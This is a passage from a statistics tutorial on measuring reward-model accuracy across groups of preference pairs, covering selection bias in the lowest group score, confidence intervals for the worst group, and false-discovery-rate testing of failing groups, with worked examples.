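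The bias is largest when the true accuracies are close together, because chance then decides which group comes last. If one group is far below the rest, it comes last in nearly every test set and the bias almost disappears. On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores about five standard errors lower on precise instruction following than on its next-lowest domain, so its lowest score has almost no selection bias. The same is true of the length groups Zhao and colleagues used, which had more than 2,000 pairs each and scores several points apart.

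Positive correlation between group scores also reduces the bias. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces an illustration in which two groups have the same true accuracy and each score is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. At least one score is too low 75% of the time if the scores are independent, but only 50% of the time if their errors always match, in which case the minimum is right on average. Benchmarks that translate the same prompts into several languages may have positively correlated scores, since an unusually hard set of prompts lowers all of them. If every two of $K$ equal groups have a correlation of $r$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 7.5-point bias to 5.3 points.

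### Small groups come last most often

When groups differ in size, the smallest have the noisiest scores and so are most likely to score lowest. Suppose a reward model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 groups, and one group has 25 pairs while the others have 400 each. The standard error is 8 points for the small group and 2 points for each of the others. The small group scores lowest in about 32% of test sets, and each of the others does so in fewer than 4%.

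The small group is about as likely to have the highest observed score as the lowest. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, found this pattern in the reading scores of 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. The 50 smallest schools made up 3% of the total but accounted for nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools and six of the 50 highest. Across all the schools, these scores were unrelated to school size. In the 1990s and early 2000s, foundations spent heavily on smaller schools, partly because small schools were overrepresented among the highest scorers.

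An evaluator can look for the same pattern in a table of group scores. Sampling error is a likely reason if small groups fill both the top and the bottom, but if they appear only at the bottom, they may be harder for the model. Sampling error and real differences can also occur together. Among older pupils, Wainer again found small schools at both extremes, but larger schools did better on average, perhaps because they could offer more specialised teaching. Rare languages and unusual topics may likewise have few test pairs and also be real weaknesses, because the reward model's training data probably contained few examples of them.

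### A ranking that comes out backwards

The bias can also make the worse of two reward models look better. Model A is truly 80% accurate in all 20 groups. Model B is truly 75% accurate in one group and 90% in the other 19, so Model A's worst-group accuracy is five points higher.

| | True worst-group accuracy | Expected lowest score, 100 pairs per group | Expected lowest score, 500 pairs per group |
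|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| Model B | 75% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

With 100 pairs per group, any of model A's 20 groups can score low by chance, so its expected lowest score is about 7.5 points below its true worst-group accuracy. Model B's lowest score has almost no bias, because its other groups are too far above 75% to score lowest often. If the two models' results are independent, B has the higher observed minimum in about two thirds of test sets. The expected minimums are equal at about 225 pairs per group, and A's is higher only with larger groups.

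Testing two reward models on the same preference pairs doesn't remove the bias from a comparison of their lowest group scores. It can reduce the random variation in the difference between those scores, but it doesn't change the expected value of either one, however strongly the models' results are correlated. The biases would cancel only if they were equal, and each depends on how that model's accuracy varies across the groups.

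This bias is a problem for research on training methods that aim to make accuracy more even across groups. If a method turned model B into model A, it would raise true worst-group accuracy from 75% to 80%, but an evaluator with 100 pairs per group would probably report that worst-group accuracy had fallen. Choosing the model with the highest observed minimum from many candidates adds a second selection, which can push the reported figure upward.

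### Two targets: the worst group and the group that came last

So far the comparison has been with $A_{\text{worst}}$, the lowest true accuracy of any group. An evaluator may instead want the true accuracy of the particular group that came last. Call that group $\hat g$ and its true accuracy $A_{\hat g}$. Since no group's true accuracy is below the lowest one,

$$A_{\text{worst}} \le A_{\hat g}$$

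The two are equal when the group that came last really is the worst, or ties for it.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, draw the same distinction for experiments in which a company tests several options and adopts the one with the best result. They call the error relative to the truly best option the "global" winner's curse and the error relative to the chosen option the "selective" one. For the lowest score, their identity becomes

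$$(A_{\hat g} - \hat A_{\min}) - (A_{\text{worst}} - \hat A_{\min}) = A_{\hat g} - A_{\text{worst}}$$

The right-hand side is the loss from picking the wrong group, which decision theorists call regret. Regret is never negative, so on average the observed minimum is at least as far below the second target as below the first.

For example, suppose two groups of 100 pairs have true accuracies of 70% and 75%. The better group scores lower about 21% of the time. The expected lowest score is 69.2%, which is 0.8 points below the lowest true accuracy. The group that scores lowest has an average true accuracy of 71.1%, so its score underestimates its true accuracy by 1.8 points on average.

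The lowest true accuracy among the listed groups is the target to use for a guarantee, because accuracy on any mix of those groups can't fall below it. It suits someone who doesn't know which prompts a reward model will face, or who has to certify a minimum standard. The true accuracy of the group with the lowest observed score doesn't provide this bound, because another group's true accuracy may be lower.

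The second target is the score to expect if the same group is tested again. This matters to a developer who plans to collect training data for the weakest group and measure the improvement. With 20 groups all truly at 80%, the group that comes last scores about 72.5% but would average 80% on fresh pairs. The developer would therefore see a gain of about 7.5 points even if the new training data had no effect. Testing the old and new models on the same fresh pairs from that group avoids this error.

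The two targets are easy to confuse. In 2006, Smith and Winkler published simulated biases for the highest of three estimates whose true values were evenly spaced. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced these figures because of a simulation error. The withdrawn figures match the bias for the first target, although the 2006 paper was about the second. The table restates both sets of figures for the lowest of three group scores, with gaps and biases in standard errors.

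| Gap between neighbouring true accuracies | How often the truly worst group comes last | Bias for the lowest true accuracy | Bias for the group that came last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all three tied | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The two targets are equal when the groups are tied, because any group chosen is then a worst group, and nearly equal when the groups are far apart. They differ most when the gap is moderate. With a gap of one standard error, the bias for the second target is more than twice the bias for the first.

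### Why there is no general correction

Adding $m_K$ standard errors to the lowest score would remove the bias if all groups were equally accurate. But for model B, it would turn an almost unbiased 75% into more than 80%. The right correction depends on the true accuracies, which are unknown. Van Hasselt cites proofs that no unbiased estimator of the highest true mean exists for normal and many other distributions. The true minimum has a kink where one group replaces another as the worst, and noisy data can't show exactly where that point is.

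The evaluator can avoid the downward bias by using half of the pairs to choose the lowest-scoring group and the other half to measure it. Because the second half wasn't used to choose the group, its score is an unbiased estimate of that group's true accuracy. But the chosen group may not be the worst, so this score is higher than $A_{\text{worst}}$ on average. Cross-fitting repeats the process with the halves swapped and averages the two results, which uses more of the data but has the same upward bias.

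The ordinary minimum is thus too low on average, and the split estimate is too high. Van Hasselt recommends calculating both and treating close agreement as a sign that they are accurate. He advises against averaging them because either can have a much larger error than the other. In one of his simulations, with 30 website advertisements, even the least biased form of cross-validation had a larger bias than the uncorrected maximum.

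Berman and colleagues compared nine procedures in simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 observations in total. When the options were equally good, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimates for both the chosen option and the truly best one. When the differences were small to moderate, cross-fitting was still best for the chosen option, but a bootstrap correction was better for the truly best one. When the differences were large (2.5 to 5.7 standard errors of one option's mean), the uncorrected score was best. This suggests that a reward model's lowest score needs little correction if the next-lowest group is several standard errors above it.

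Splitting the data also makes it harder to find the worst group. In the example with groups at 70% and 75%, an evaluator who uses 50 pairs per group to choose picks the wrong one 29% of the time, compared with 21% for 100 pairs. So it makes sense to use all the data when the only aim is to decide which group to investigate first, even if estimating that group's accuracy requires fresh pairs.

The adjusted estimates from the previous section can also reduce selection bias, because they pull extreme scores towards the average. Ben-Haim notes that a Bayesian estimate removes the bias if its prior is right, and asks where such a prior would come from. A flat prior, which treats all values as equally likely, isn't a safe default. Van Hasselt gives an example with two quantities that are both truly 50%, each measured with two observations. On average, the higher observed score is 65.6%, and a Bayesian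 estimate with a flat prior gives 65.8%. By symmetry, the same prior would put the lowest value at 34.2% on average, almost 16 points too low. A flat prior implies, before any data, that the lowest of several accuracies is probably low.

### Measured gaps between groups

Selection biases the highest observed score upward just as it biases the lowest downward, and both biases widen the gap between them. If 20 groups of 100 pairs each have a true accuracy of 80%, the highest score averages about 87.5% and the lowest about 72.5%, so the expected gap is about 15 points even though the true gap is zero.

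In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the variance. They proved that several are biased upward and simulated all six. In the simulations, they divided about 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups with evenly spaced true accuracies, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Every measure overstated the true differences, and the bias grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore appear to treat languages less equally than age groups only because there are more languages.

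Lum and colleagues recommend using the variance because its bias has a simple formula. The variance of the measured accuracies equals, on average, the variance of the true accuracies plus the average squared standard error. Subtracting the second part gives

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_g (\hat A_g - \bar A)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_g s_g^2$$

where $\bar A$ is the unweighted mean of the group accuracies and $s_g$ is the standard error of group $g$. A negative result becomes zero. If 20 group scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and each has a standard error of 4 points, the estimated true variation is $16 - 16 = 0$. If their standard deviation is 8 points, the estimate is $64 - 16 = 48$, or a true standard deviation of about 6.9 points. In the first case, the lowest score is probably far below the true minimum. The estimate doesn't correct the minimum itself, though, and one failing group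 among many accurate ones may raise the variance only a little.

Bootstrapping is a natural way to get an interval for $\hat V$, but it adds a second layer of sampling error. The measured accuracies already vary around the true ones. Each bootstrap sample draws from the measured results, so its accuracies vary around the measured accuracies. The total sampling variance for a group is then

$$\frac{2A_g(1-A_g)}{n_g} - \frac{A_g(1-A_g)}{n_g^2}$$

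which is almost twice the original. Lum and colleagues subtract this larger amount from the variance of each bootstrap sample and call the result a double-corrected estimate. They tested it with 100 groups and about 5,000 observations. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance.

| True accuracies | Group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
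|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80% | 50 each | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| All 80% | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| 10% to 90% | 50 each | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| 10% to 90% | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The choice of estimate can also change the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict from US census records whether people earned more than $50,000. They compared how often it correctly identified high earners across age and racial groups, some of them very small. The uncorrected intervals suggested clear differences by both age and race, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

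Bootstrapping the lowest score has the same problem. With 20 groups of 100 pairs, each with a true accuracy of 80%, resampling adds noise to scores that are already noisy. This doubles the variance and raises the effective standard error from 4 to about 5.7 points. The lowest score in a bootstrap sample is then about 69.4% on average, compared with an observed minimum of 72.5%. A standard bootstrap correction would estimate the bias as this three-point drop and raise the observed minimum to about 75.6%, which removes less than half of the error. Ordinary confidence intervals around the lowest score fail for related reasons.

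## Putting a confidence interval on the worst group

An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains a group's true accuracy in 95% of test sets if the evaluator chose the group in advance. If the evaluator instead chooses the group because it scored lowest, that score tends to be too low, and the true accuracy often lies above the interval.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, measured this failure by simulation. They gave each of 100 candidates a normally distributed score with a standard error of 1, picked the candidate with the highest score and put an ordinary 90% interval around that score. When all 100 true values were 0, the interval contained the chosen candidate's true value in 0.85% of 2,000 simulated datasets. When one candidate's true value was 3.5 and the rest were 0, coverage was 77.9%, and when that candidate's true value was 7, coverage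 was 88.8%. By symmetry, picking the lowest score gives the same coverage if the signs of the true values are reversed.

The first result follows from simple arithmetic. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, so it misses if any of the 100 scores is more than 1.645 standard errors above its true value. The probability that none is that far above is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. For a reward model that is equally accurate in all $K$ groups, a 95% interval around the lowest score contains that group's true accuracy with a probability of about $0.975^K$, which is 88% for five groups, 60% for 20 and 8% for 100.

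The remedy depends on whether the evaluator wants an interval for the lowest true accuracy of any group, $A_{\text{worst}}$, or for the true accuracy of the group with the lowest measured accuracy, $A_{\hat g}$.

### Bounds for the lowest true accuracy

Suppose an evaluator calculates an ordinary one-sided 95% lower bound $L_g$ for each group. The smallest of these bounds is a valid 95% lower bound for $A_{\text{worst}}$, however many groups there are. To see why, let $w$ be the truly worst group. The evaluator doesn't know which group this is, but it doesn't depend on the test data, so $L_w$ is at or below $A_w$ with the usual 95% probability. The smallest bound can't be higher than $L_w$, so with at least the same probability

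$$\min_g L_g \le L_w \le A_w = A_{\text{worst}}$$

Upper bounds do need a correction. The smallest upper bound fails if any one of the groups has a bound below $A_{\text{worst}}$, and every extra group adds another chance of this. With equally accurate, independent groups, the smallest of the uncorrected 95% upper bounds holds with probability $0.95^K$, which is 77% for five groups and 36% for 20. The solution is to calculate each upper bound $U_g$ with an error probability of $\alpha/K$ instead of $\alpha$. A bound below $A_{\text{worst}}$ is also below its own group's accuracy, so

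$$P\big(\min_g U_g < A_{\text{worst}}\big) \le \sum_g P(U_g < A_g) \le K \cdot \frac{\alpha}{K} = \alpha$$

Neither argument requires the groups to be independent, so both bounds remain valid when groups overlap.

The table gives an example with five groups. Each upper bound has an error probability of 1%, which is 5% divided by five.

| Pairs | Score | Standard error | 95% lower bound | 99% upper bound |
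|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 88% | 1.5 | 85.6% | 91.4% |
| 450 | 84% | 1.7 | 81.2% | 88.0% |
| 200 | 78% | 2.9 | 73.2% | 84.8% |
| 160 | 74% | 3.5 | 68.3% | 82.1% |
| 100 | 72% | 4.5 | 64.6% | 82.4% |

The evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the reward model is at least 64.6% accurate in every group. They can also state with 95% confidence that its accuracy is at most 82.1% in at least one group. The upper bound comes from the group of 160 pairs rather than the lowest-scoring group, because the larger group has a smaller standard error. The evaluator can be at least 90% confident that both statements are true. For 95% confidence in both, the bounds are 63.2% and 82.9%.

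These figures use the normal approximation. Wilson bounds, which are more reliable for small groups, are about 64% and 81%. If several pairs come from the same user or prompt, the calculation needs the clustered standard error.

To certify that a model is above 60% in every group, an evaluator therefore only needs to check that each group's own uncorrected bound is above 60%. However, the combined bound can be far below the truth. With 20 groups of 100 pairs each and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, it averages about 65%, because the lowest score is about 7.5 points too low even before the evaluator subtracts a margin of error.

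A very small group can also determine the combined bound even if its score isn't low. If the example had a sixth group with 12 correct out of 15 (80%), its lower bound would be 63.0%, below the 64.6% for the group that scored 72%. This is another reason to set a minimum group size in advance. The direct way to raise the combined bound is to collect more pairs for the group with the lowest bound. Without the sixth group, if the 72% group had 400 pairs instead of 100 and the same score, the combined bound would rise to 68.3%.

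An evaluator who suspects a particular group before seeing any scores can get a tighter upper bound on the lowest accuracy. The lowest accuracy can't be higher than any group's accuracy, so the suspected group's ordinary 95% upper bound is valid without correction, even if another group is the worst. If the evaluator had named the group of 100 in advance, the upper bound would be 79.4% instead of 82.1%.

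### Intervals for the group that came last

The lower bound above also holds for $A_{\hat g}$, the accuracy of the group that came last, because $A_{\hat g}$ is never below $A_{\text{worst}}$. The upper bound doesn't, because an upper bound computed from the group of 160 limits the lowest accuracy but not the accuracy of the group of 100.

Statisticians have proposed several intervals for this target, mostly designed for the highest of several estimates. Reversing the signs adapts those to the lowest. The table shows the resulting intervals for the group of 100 pairs that scored 72%. In the first column, the other groups are those in the example. In the second, the other four groups have 500 pairs each and score 95%.

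| 95% interval for the lowest scorer | Next-lowest score is 74% | All other scores are 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, uncorrected | 63.2% to 80.8% | 63.2% to 80.8% |
| Data splitting | 59.6% to 84.4% | 59.6% to 84.4% |
| Simultaneous (Bonferroni) | 60.4% to 83.6% | 60.4% to 83.6% |
| Bonferroni with uncorrected lower end | 63.2% to 83.6% | 63.2% to 83.6% |
| Conditional | 64.0% to 100% | 63.2% to 80.8% |
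| Hybrid | 63.8% to 86.7% | 63.0% to 81.0% |
| Zoom correction | 61.1% to 83.6% | 63.2% to 83.6% |

All the calculations assume normal errors and independent groups. The splitting row also assumes that the same group is worst in the first half of the data and has the same score of 72% in the second half.

### Splitting the data

If an evaluator picks the worst group using half of the pairs and measures its accuracy on the other half, an ordinary confidence interval from the second half has full coverage without correction, whichever group they picked. The two halves must be independent, so all pairs from one user or prompt belong in the same half. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the evaluator doesn't need to follow a written rule when picking the group, because nothing they do with the first half can affect the second.

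Halving the data multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{2}$, so the interval is about 41% wider than one that uses all the pairs. Near-ties between groups don't widen the interval, but they make the choice of worst group close to random, so two evaluators who split the same data differently may report on different groups. Fixing the random seed in advance prevents anyone from trying several splits and keeping the most convenient one.

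We can split the data even when a publication gives only the number of correct pairs in each group. For a group with 72 correct out of 100, we draw 50 results at random from 72 successes and 28 failures, and use the remaining 50 as the second half. This is a simple case of data thinning, a family of methods that Neufeld and colleagues review. The split requires independent pairs, because the published count doesn't show which pairs belong together.

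Data carving, a refinement of data splitting, uses one part of the data to choose the group and all of it to calculate the interval, with a correction for the choice. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that carving is strictly more powerful than splitting, but say software for carving is not readily available.

### Simultaneous intervals

Another approach is to make the intervals for all $K$ groups wide enough that they all contain their true values at once in 95% of test sets. The evaluator then reports the interval for the group with the lowest measured accuracy. The Bonferroni method does this by giving each interval an error probability of $5\%/K$. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, while the Bonferroni interval extends 2.58 for five groups, 3.02 for 20 and 3.48 for 100.

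The method needs only an interval for each group that would be valid on its own. It makes no assumption about how the groups' errors are related, though an evaluator who knows their correlations can get slightly narrower intervals. The width doesn't depend on how close the scores are, so near-ties cause no problems, but the interval is wider than necessary when one group is clearly the worst.

Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, object that an interval centred on a biased score has to be wide to make up for the bias. They simulated 100 scores, each with a true value of 0, and added random noise before picking the highest. They then found the narrowest symmetric interval with a given coverage, which requires knowing the true values. Even this interval was wider on average than one that corrected for the selection directly.

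For the lowest group, the bound from the previous section removes part of the width that the Bonferroni correction adds. The lower end of the interval becomes the smallest of the groups' uncorrected lower bounds, and the upper end is the Bonferroni upper bound for the lowest-scoring group. Each end has a total error probability of 2.5%. In the example, the interval shrinks from 60.4–83.6% to 63.2–83.6%. Its coverage is still at least 95%, with no new assumptions.

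### Conditional intervals

A conditional interval takes into account that the group came last. Its score $X$ must then have been below the next-lowest score, $l$. If $X$ would otherwise follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard error $\sigma$, the selection cuts off the part of the curve above $l$:

$$P(X \le x \mid X < l) = \frac{\Phi\big((x-\mu)/\sigma\big)}{\Phi\big((l-\mu)/\sigma\big)}$$

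Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The evaluator sets $x$ to the observed score and finds the values of $\mu$ that make this probability 97.5% and 2.5%. These are the lower and upper ends of the interval, respectively.

The formula assumes independent groups, approximately normal scores and known standard errors. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) developed the method for the best of several options, including options with known correlations.

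When the next-lowest score is far away, the cut-off removes almost nothing, so the interval is almost the same as the ordinary one. A near-tie can make the interval too wide to be useful. In the example, the score of 72% is two points below the cut-off at 74%. True accuracies of 80% and 95% would both produce scores bunched just below the cut-off, so the observed score hardly distinguishes them. The formula puts the upper end of the interval at about 110%, which rules out nothing because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the expected width of such intervals is infinite.

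Andrews and colleagues found the same problem in real data from a charity that sent fundraising letters to 50,083 people, testing 36 offers of matched donations against a control letter. The best letter raised $1.52 per person and the second best $1.51. The ordinary 95% interval for the best letter was $0.83 to $2.20. The conditional interval was −$47.66 to $1.42, and its lower end was uninformative because donations can't be negative.

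Adding a little random noise to the scores before choosing the worst group avoids infinitely wide intervals but makes the choice slightly worse. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (Perry and Witten, 2026) gives a version that needs only a p-value for each group. This could be the probability of a score at least as low as the observed one if the true accuracy were 80%. The method randomly splits each p-value into two parts, one for choosing the group and one for testing it. A more powerful version uses the chosen group's original p-value in the test. With an even split and a 5% error level, this version always rejects when that p-value is 0.0025 or less, regardless of the number of groups. Bonferroni requires a smaller p-value when there are more than 20 groups. The test assumes independent groups and continuous p-values, so p-values from counts of correct pairs need converting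 first.

### The hybrid interval

Andrews and colleagues combine the last two approaches to limit the damage from near-ties. For a 95% interval, the steps are as follows.

1. Calculate a simultaneous interval with an error probability $\beta$ of 0.5%, a tenth of the total. For the group of 100, it extends 3.29 standard errors each way, from 57.2% to 86.8%.
2. Repeat the conditional calculation on the assumption that the true accuracy is inside this interval. The normal curve is now cut off on both sides, at $\mu - 3.29\sigma$ and at the lower of $l$ and $\mu + 3.29\sigma$.
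3. Use an error probability of $(\alpha-\beta)/(1-\beta)$, or 4.52%, in the second step. This keeps the total error within 5%.

The hybrid interval always lies inside the interval from step 1, so a near-tie can no longer make it infinitely wide. If one group is clearly the worst, the hybrid extends at most 2.0025 standard errors each way, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. The hybrid needs the same assumptions as the conditional interval.

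In the charity experiment, the hybrid interval was $0.19 to $1.47. Andrews and colleagues also drew 10,000 new samples from the same data, treating the original averages as the true values. The table gives results for nominal 95% intervals before the researchers cut off negative amounts.

| Interval | Coverage | Median width |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | $1.88 |
| Simultaneous | 100% | $3.08 |
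| Conditional | 97% | $5.91 |
| Hybrid | 97% | $2.56 |

The hybrid's advantage is smaller in the five-group example. The hybrid interval is 22.9 points wide, compared with 23.2 for the symmetric Bonferroni interval, and its upper end is three points higher. The Bonferroni interval with the uncorrected lower end is 20.4 points wide and easier to calculate. When the other groups all score 95%, the hybrid is clearly better than both.

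### The zoom correction

The zoom correction reduces the Bonferroni penalty by ignoring groups that had little chance of scoring lowest. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a simple procedure for groups with equal standard errors. It calculates the upper end of an interval around the lowest score as follows.

1. Calculate the Bonferroni half-width for all $K$ groups.
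2. Take the group with the highest score. If its gap from the lowest score is more than four half-widths, drop it and deduct a small amount from the error probability to pay for this.
3. Recalculate the half-width for the remaining groups and repeat, stopping at the first group whose gap is too small.

The lower end uses the same steps, but with a limit of two half-widths. For example, suppose there are 20 groups, each with a standard error of two points. Two groups score 60% and 62%, and the other 18 score 90%. Bonferroni gives an interval of about 6 points either side of 60%. The zoom correction drops the 18 high-scoring groups, which narrows the interval to about 4.5 points either side, compared with 3.9 for an uncorrected interval.

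The method is valid for any dependence between the groups, and it doesn't need normal errors if the evaluator has another way to bound their size. Its interval is never wider than Bonferroni's, even when groups nearly tie. In settings like this example, the same interval also covers $A_{\text{worst}}$. The method can also list the groups that might truly be the worst by including every group within two half-widths of the lowest score, which here means the groups at 60% and 62%. Zrnic and Fithian used such lists for the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where the 90% list of models that might have the highest win rate had six models, compared with nine under Bonferroni.

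The method is less useful for small groups of preference pairs because the upper end improves only if some groups score at least four half-widths above the lowest. With 20 groups of 100 pairs and accuracies near 80%, the Bonferroni half-width is about 12 points, so the required gap is about 48 points. The table of intervals uses a version of the method for unequal standard errors, and its upper end stays at 83.6% even when every other group is 23 points above the lowest.

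In simulations by Zrnic and Fithian, the zoom and hybrid intervals usually had similar widths, but the hybrid was wider when there were many candidates. They suggest using the zoom correction in the hybrid's first step when the correction's assumptions hold.

### Fixing the list and the selection rule

A correction for selection must account for every group that could have been selected. If an evaluator examines 40 groups and publishes the ten most interesting, the Bonferroni calculation should still use $K = 40$.

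The list of candidate groups should also stay fixed while the evaluator corrects for choosing the worst one. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, study this issue in clinical trials, where researchers search for patients whom a treatment harms or helps unusually much. Two patient measurements with four cut-off points each produce up to 136 candidate subgroups. Their method randomly reweights the patients many times, picks the most extreme subgroup from the same list each time, and uses the average exaggeration to correct the original estimate. If an algorithm generates new subgroups in each round, the resampling may address a different question from the one about the reported subgroup.

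The same problem arises when an evaluator uses a clustering algorithm to find topics on which a reward model fails. The evaluator can avoid it by keeping the discovered groups fixed and measuring the model's accuracy on new preference pairs.

León and Anderson also argue that evaluators should report the same statistic they used to choose a subgroup. If an evaluator chooses the worst group by its shortfall from a reference model but reports its raw accuracy, the conditional formula above is wrong, because that group may not have the lowest raw accuracy. Simultaneous intervals remain valid because they cover every group on the list, however the evaluator chose one. Andrews and colleagues generalize the conditional and hybrid methods to cases where the group is chosen by one measure and the interval is for another, as long as the correlation between the two measures is known.

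Empirical Bayes estimates, which pull each group's score towards a prediction, aren't a reliable substitute for these methods. Andrews and colleagues tested them in simulations based on estimates of children's economic prospects by neighbourhood in 50 US commuting zones. The adjustment reduced the selection bias but didn't eliminate it.

### Coverage on average or for the selected group

Statisticians disagree about what an interval for a selected group should guarantee. Unconditional coverage means that 95% of intervals contain the selected group's true accuracy, averaged over all the groups that might have been selected. Conditional coverage means that the 95% rate holds separately for each group, counting only the cases where that group is selected. Data splitting and conditional intervals guarantee conditional coverage, while simultaneous, hybrid and zoom intervals guarantee only unconditional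 coverage.

Neufeld and colleagues favour conditional coverage. To show why, they simulate a case where one candidate's true value is four standard errors above all the others. The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true value of the candidate with the highest score.

| | Bonferroni | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 98.3% | 85.2% |
| Truly best candidate selected | 100% | 93.6% |
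| Another candidate selected | 81.1% | 0% |

These figures imply that the wrong candidate came first in about 9% of datasets, and that almost all of Bonferroni's misses occurred in those datasets. Researchers who choose the wrong candidate are therefore also more likely to have an interval that misses its true value. Average coverage is above the nominal level because it includes the many datasets in which the choice was easy.

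The argument for average coverage is that the stricter guarantee can make an interval useless. Neufeld and colleagues accept that the stricter guarantee sometimes removes nearly all statistical power, and that average coverage may then be more realistic. In the five-group example, the conditional interval of 64% to 100% has the guaranteed coverage for each group, but it is too wide to be of much use to a developer.

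Andrews and colleagues think the choice between conditional and average coverage depends on the application. They find conditional coverage natural for the charity experiment, because the result recommends one identifiable letter. They prefer average coverage for a programme that encourages families to move to the top third of neighbourhoods, because the question is how well the selection works overall, not how good a particular set of neighbourhoods is.

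The same distinction makes sense for reward models. A benchmark that lists the lowest group score of 100 models needs intervals that are right for most of the models, so average coverage is enough. A developer who is about to pay lawyers to write training data because a model scored lowest on legal questions has reason to want coverage conditional on that selection. If legal questions came last by bad luck, an interval with only average coverage is more likely to be too low, and the developer may pay for data the model doesn't need. Testing the model on fresh legal questions before paying for data gives conditional coverage without the very wide intervals that near-ties can cause.

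This dispute doesn't affect the bounds for $A_{\text{worst}}$, which is the same number whichever group happens to come last.

### Which method suits which claim

For Berman and colleagues, the choice of target depends on what happens after the experiment. Someone who commits to one option needs to know that option's value, while someone who will keep testing and choosing can estimate the value of the truly best one. A developer who looks for the weakest group again after every training run should therefore track $A_{\text{worst}}$.

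| Claim | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Every listed group is at least this accurate | Smallest ordinary one-sided lower bound |
| At least one listed group is no more accurate than this | Smallest upper bound at error level $\alpha/K$, or the ordinary upper bound of a group named in advance |
| The group that came last, whichever it is, has an accuracy in this range | Bonferroni with the uncorrected lower end; the hybrid if the next-lowest score is several standard errors away; the zoom correction if many groups are very far away |
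| This named group came last, and its accuracy is in this range | Fresh or held-out pairs; a conditional interval if the next-lowest score is several standard errors away |

For a safety requirement, the first row is usually the one that matters, and it is also the easiest to calculate.

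## Testing which groups a reward model fails on

To plan repairs to a reward model, a developer needs a list of every failing group. An interval for the lowest accuracy doesn't show how many groups are failing. A model with one group at 60% and 19 at 85% has the same worst-group accuracy as a model with ten groups at 60%, but it needs far less repair.

An evaluator can define failure by setting a tolerance $t$, the lowest acceptable accuracy, before seeing any scores. Group $g$ fails if $A_g < t$. The group's p-value is the probability of a score at least as low as the measured one if the true accuracy were exactly $t$. Without a tolerance, evaluators often test whether a group differs from the average, and with enough pairs that test detects differences too small to matter.

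### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

If an evaluator flags every group with a p-value below 5%, 100 groups that are all exactly at the tolerance will produce about five false flags. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false flag, but it misses many real failures. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995) is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. For $K$ groups and a target rate $q$, it works as follows.

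1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the $k$-th smallest p-value the limit $kq/K$.
3. Find the largest $k$ whose p-value is within its limit, and flag the $k$ groups with the smallest p-values.

The table shows a hypothetical reward model with a tolerance of 70% and a target rate of 5%. The p-values use the normal approximation.

| Topic | Pairs | Score | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
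| Law | 400 | 62.0% | 0.0002 | 0.0063 |
| Medicine | 150 | 60.0% | 0.0038 | 0.0125 |
| History | 250 | 64.0% | 0.0192 | 0.0188 |
| Poetry | 120 | 61.7% | 0.0232 | 0.0250 |
| Tax | 60 | 60.0% | 0.0455 | 0.0313 |
| Travel | 300 | 69.0% | 0.353 | 0.0375 |
| Coding | 500 | 78.0% | 1.000 | 0.0438 |
| Cooking | 350 | 84.0% | 1.000 | 0.0500 |

Poetry is the last topic whose p-value is within its limit, so the procedure flags law, medicine, history and poetry. It includes history even though history's p-value is slightly above its own limit. Bonferroni would apply the limit of 0.0063 to every topic and flag only law and medicine. With no correction, the evaluator would flag all four topics and tax.

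The 5% applies to the whole list, averaged over many test sets. It doesn't mean each flag has a 95% chance of being right, and the evidence that the model fails on poetry is much weaker than the evidence that it fails on law.

### Overlapping groups

The procedure needs p-values that are independent or positively related in a particular way. Groups of preference pairs often overlap, so their scores share some random error. Cherian and Candès (2023) show in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* that the procedure still works with overlapping groups when each result is either right or wrong, as it is for preference accuracy.

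A pair that belongs to both group $g$ and group $h$ contributes to the covariance of the two groups' scores in proportion to $(c_i - A_g)(c_i - A_h)$. This product is $(1-A_g)(1-A_h)$ if the model ranks the pair correctly and $A_g A_h$ if it doesn't. Neither can be negative, so overlapping groups have positively related errors. For a measure that can take many values, such as the gap between two reward scores, the product can be negative, so the proof covers only groups that don't overlap.

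The p-values come from a bootstrap. The evaluator resamples the whole test set with replacement many times and recalculates every group's accuracy. For each group, the median absolute distance between the resampled and measured accuracies, divided by 0.674, gives a standard error $s_g^*$. The p-value is then

$$p_g = \Phi\left(\frac{\hat A_g - t}{s_g^*}\right)$$

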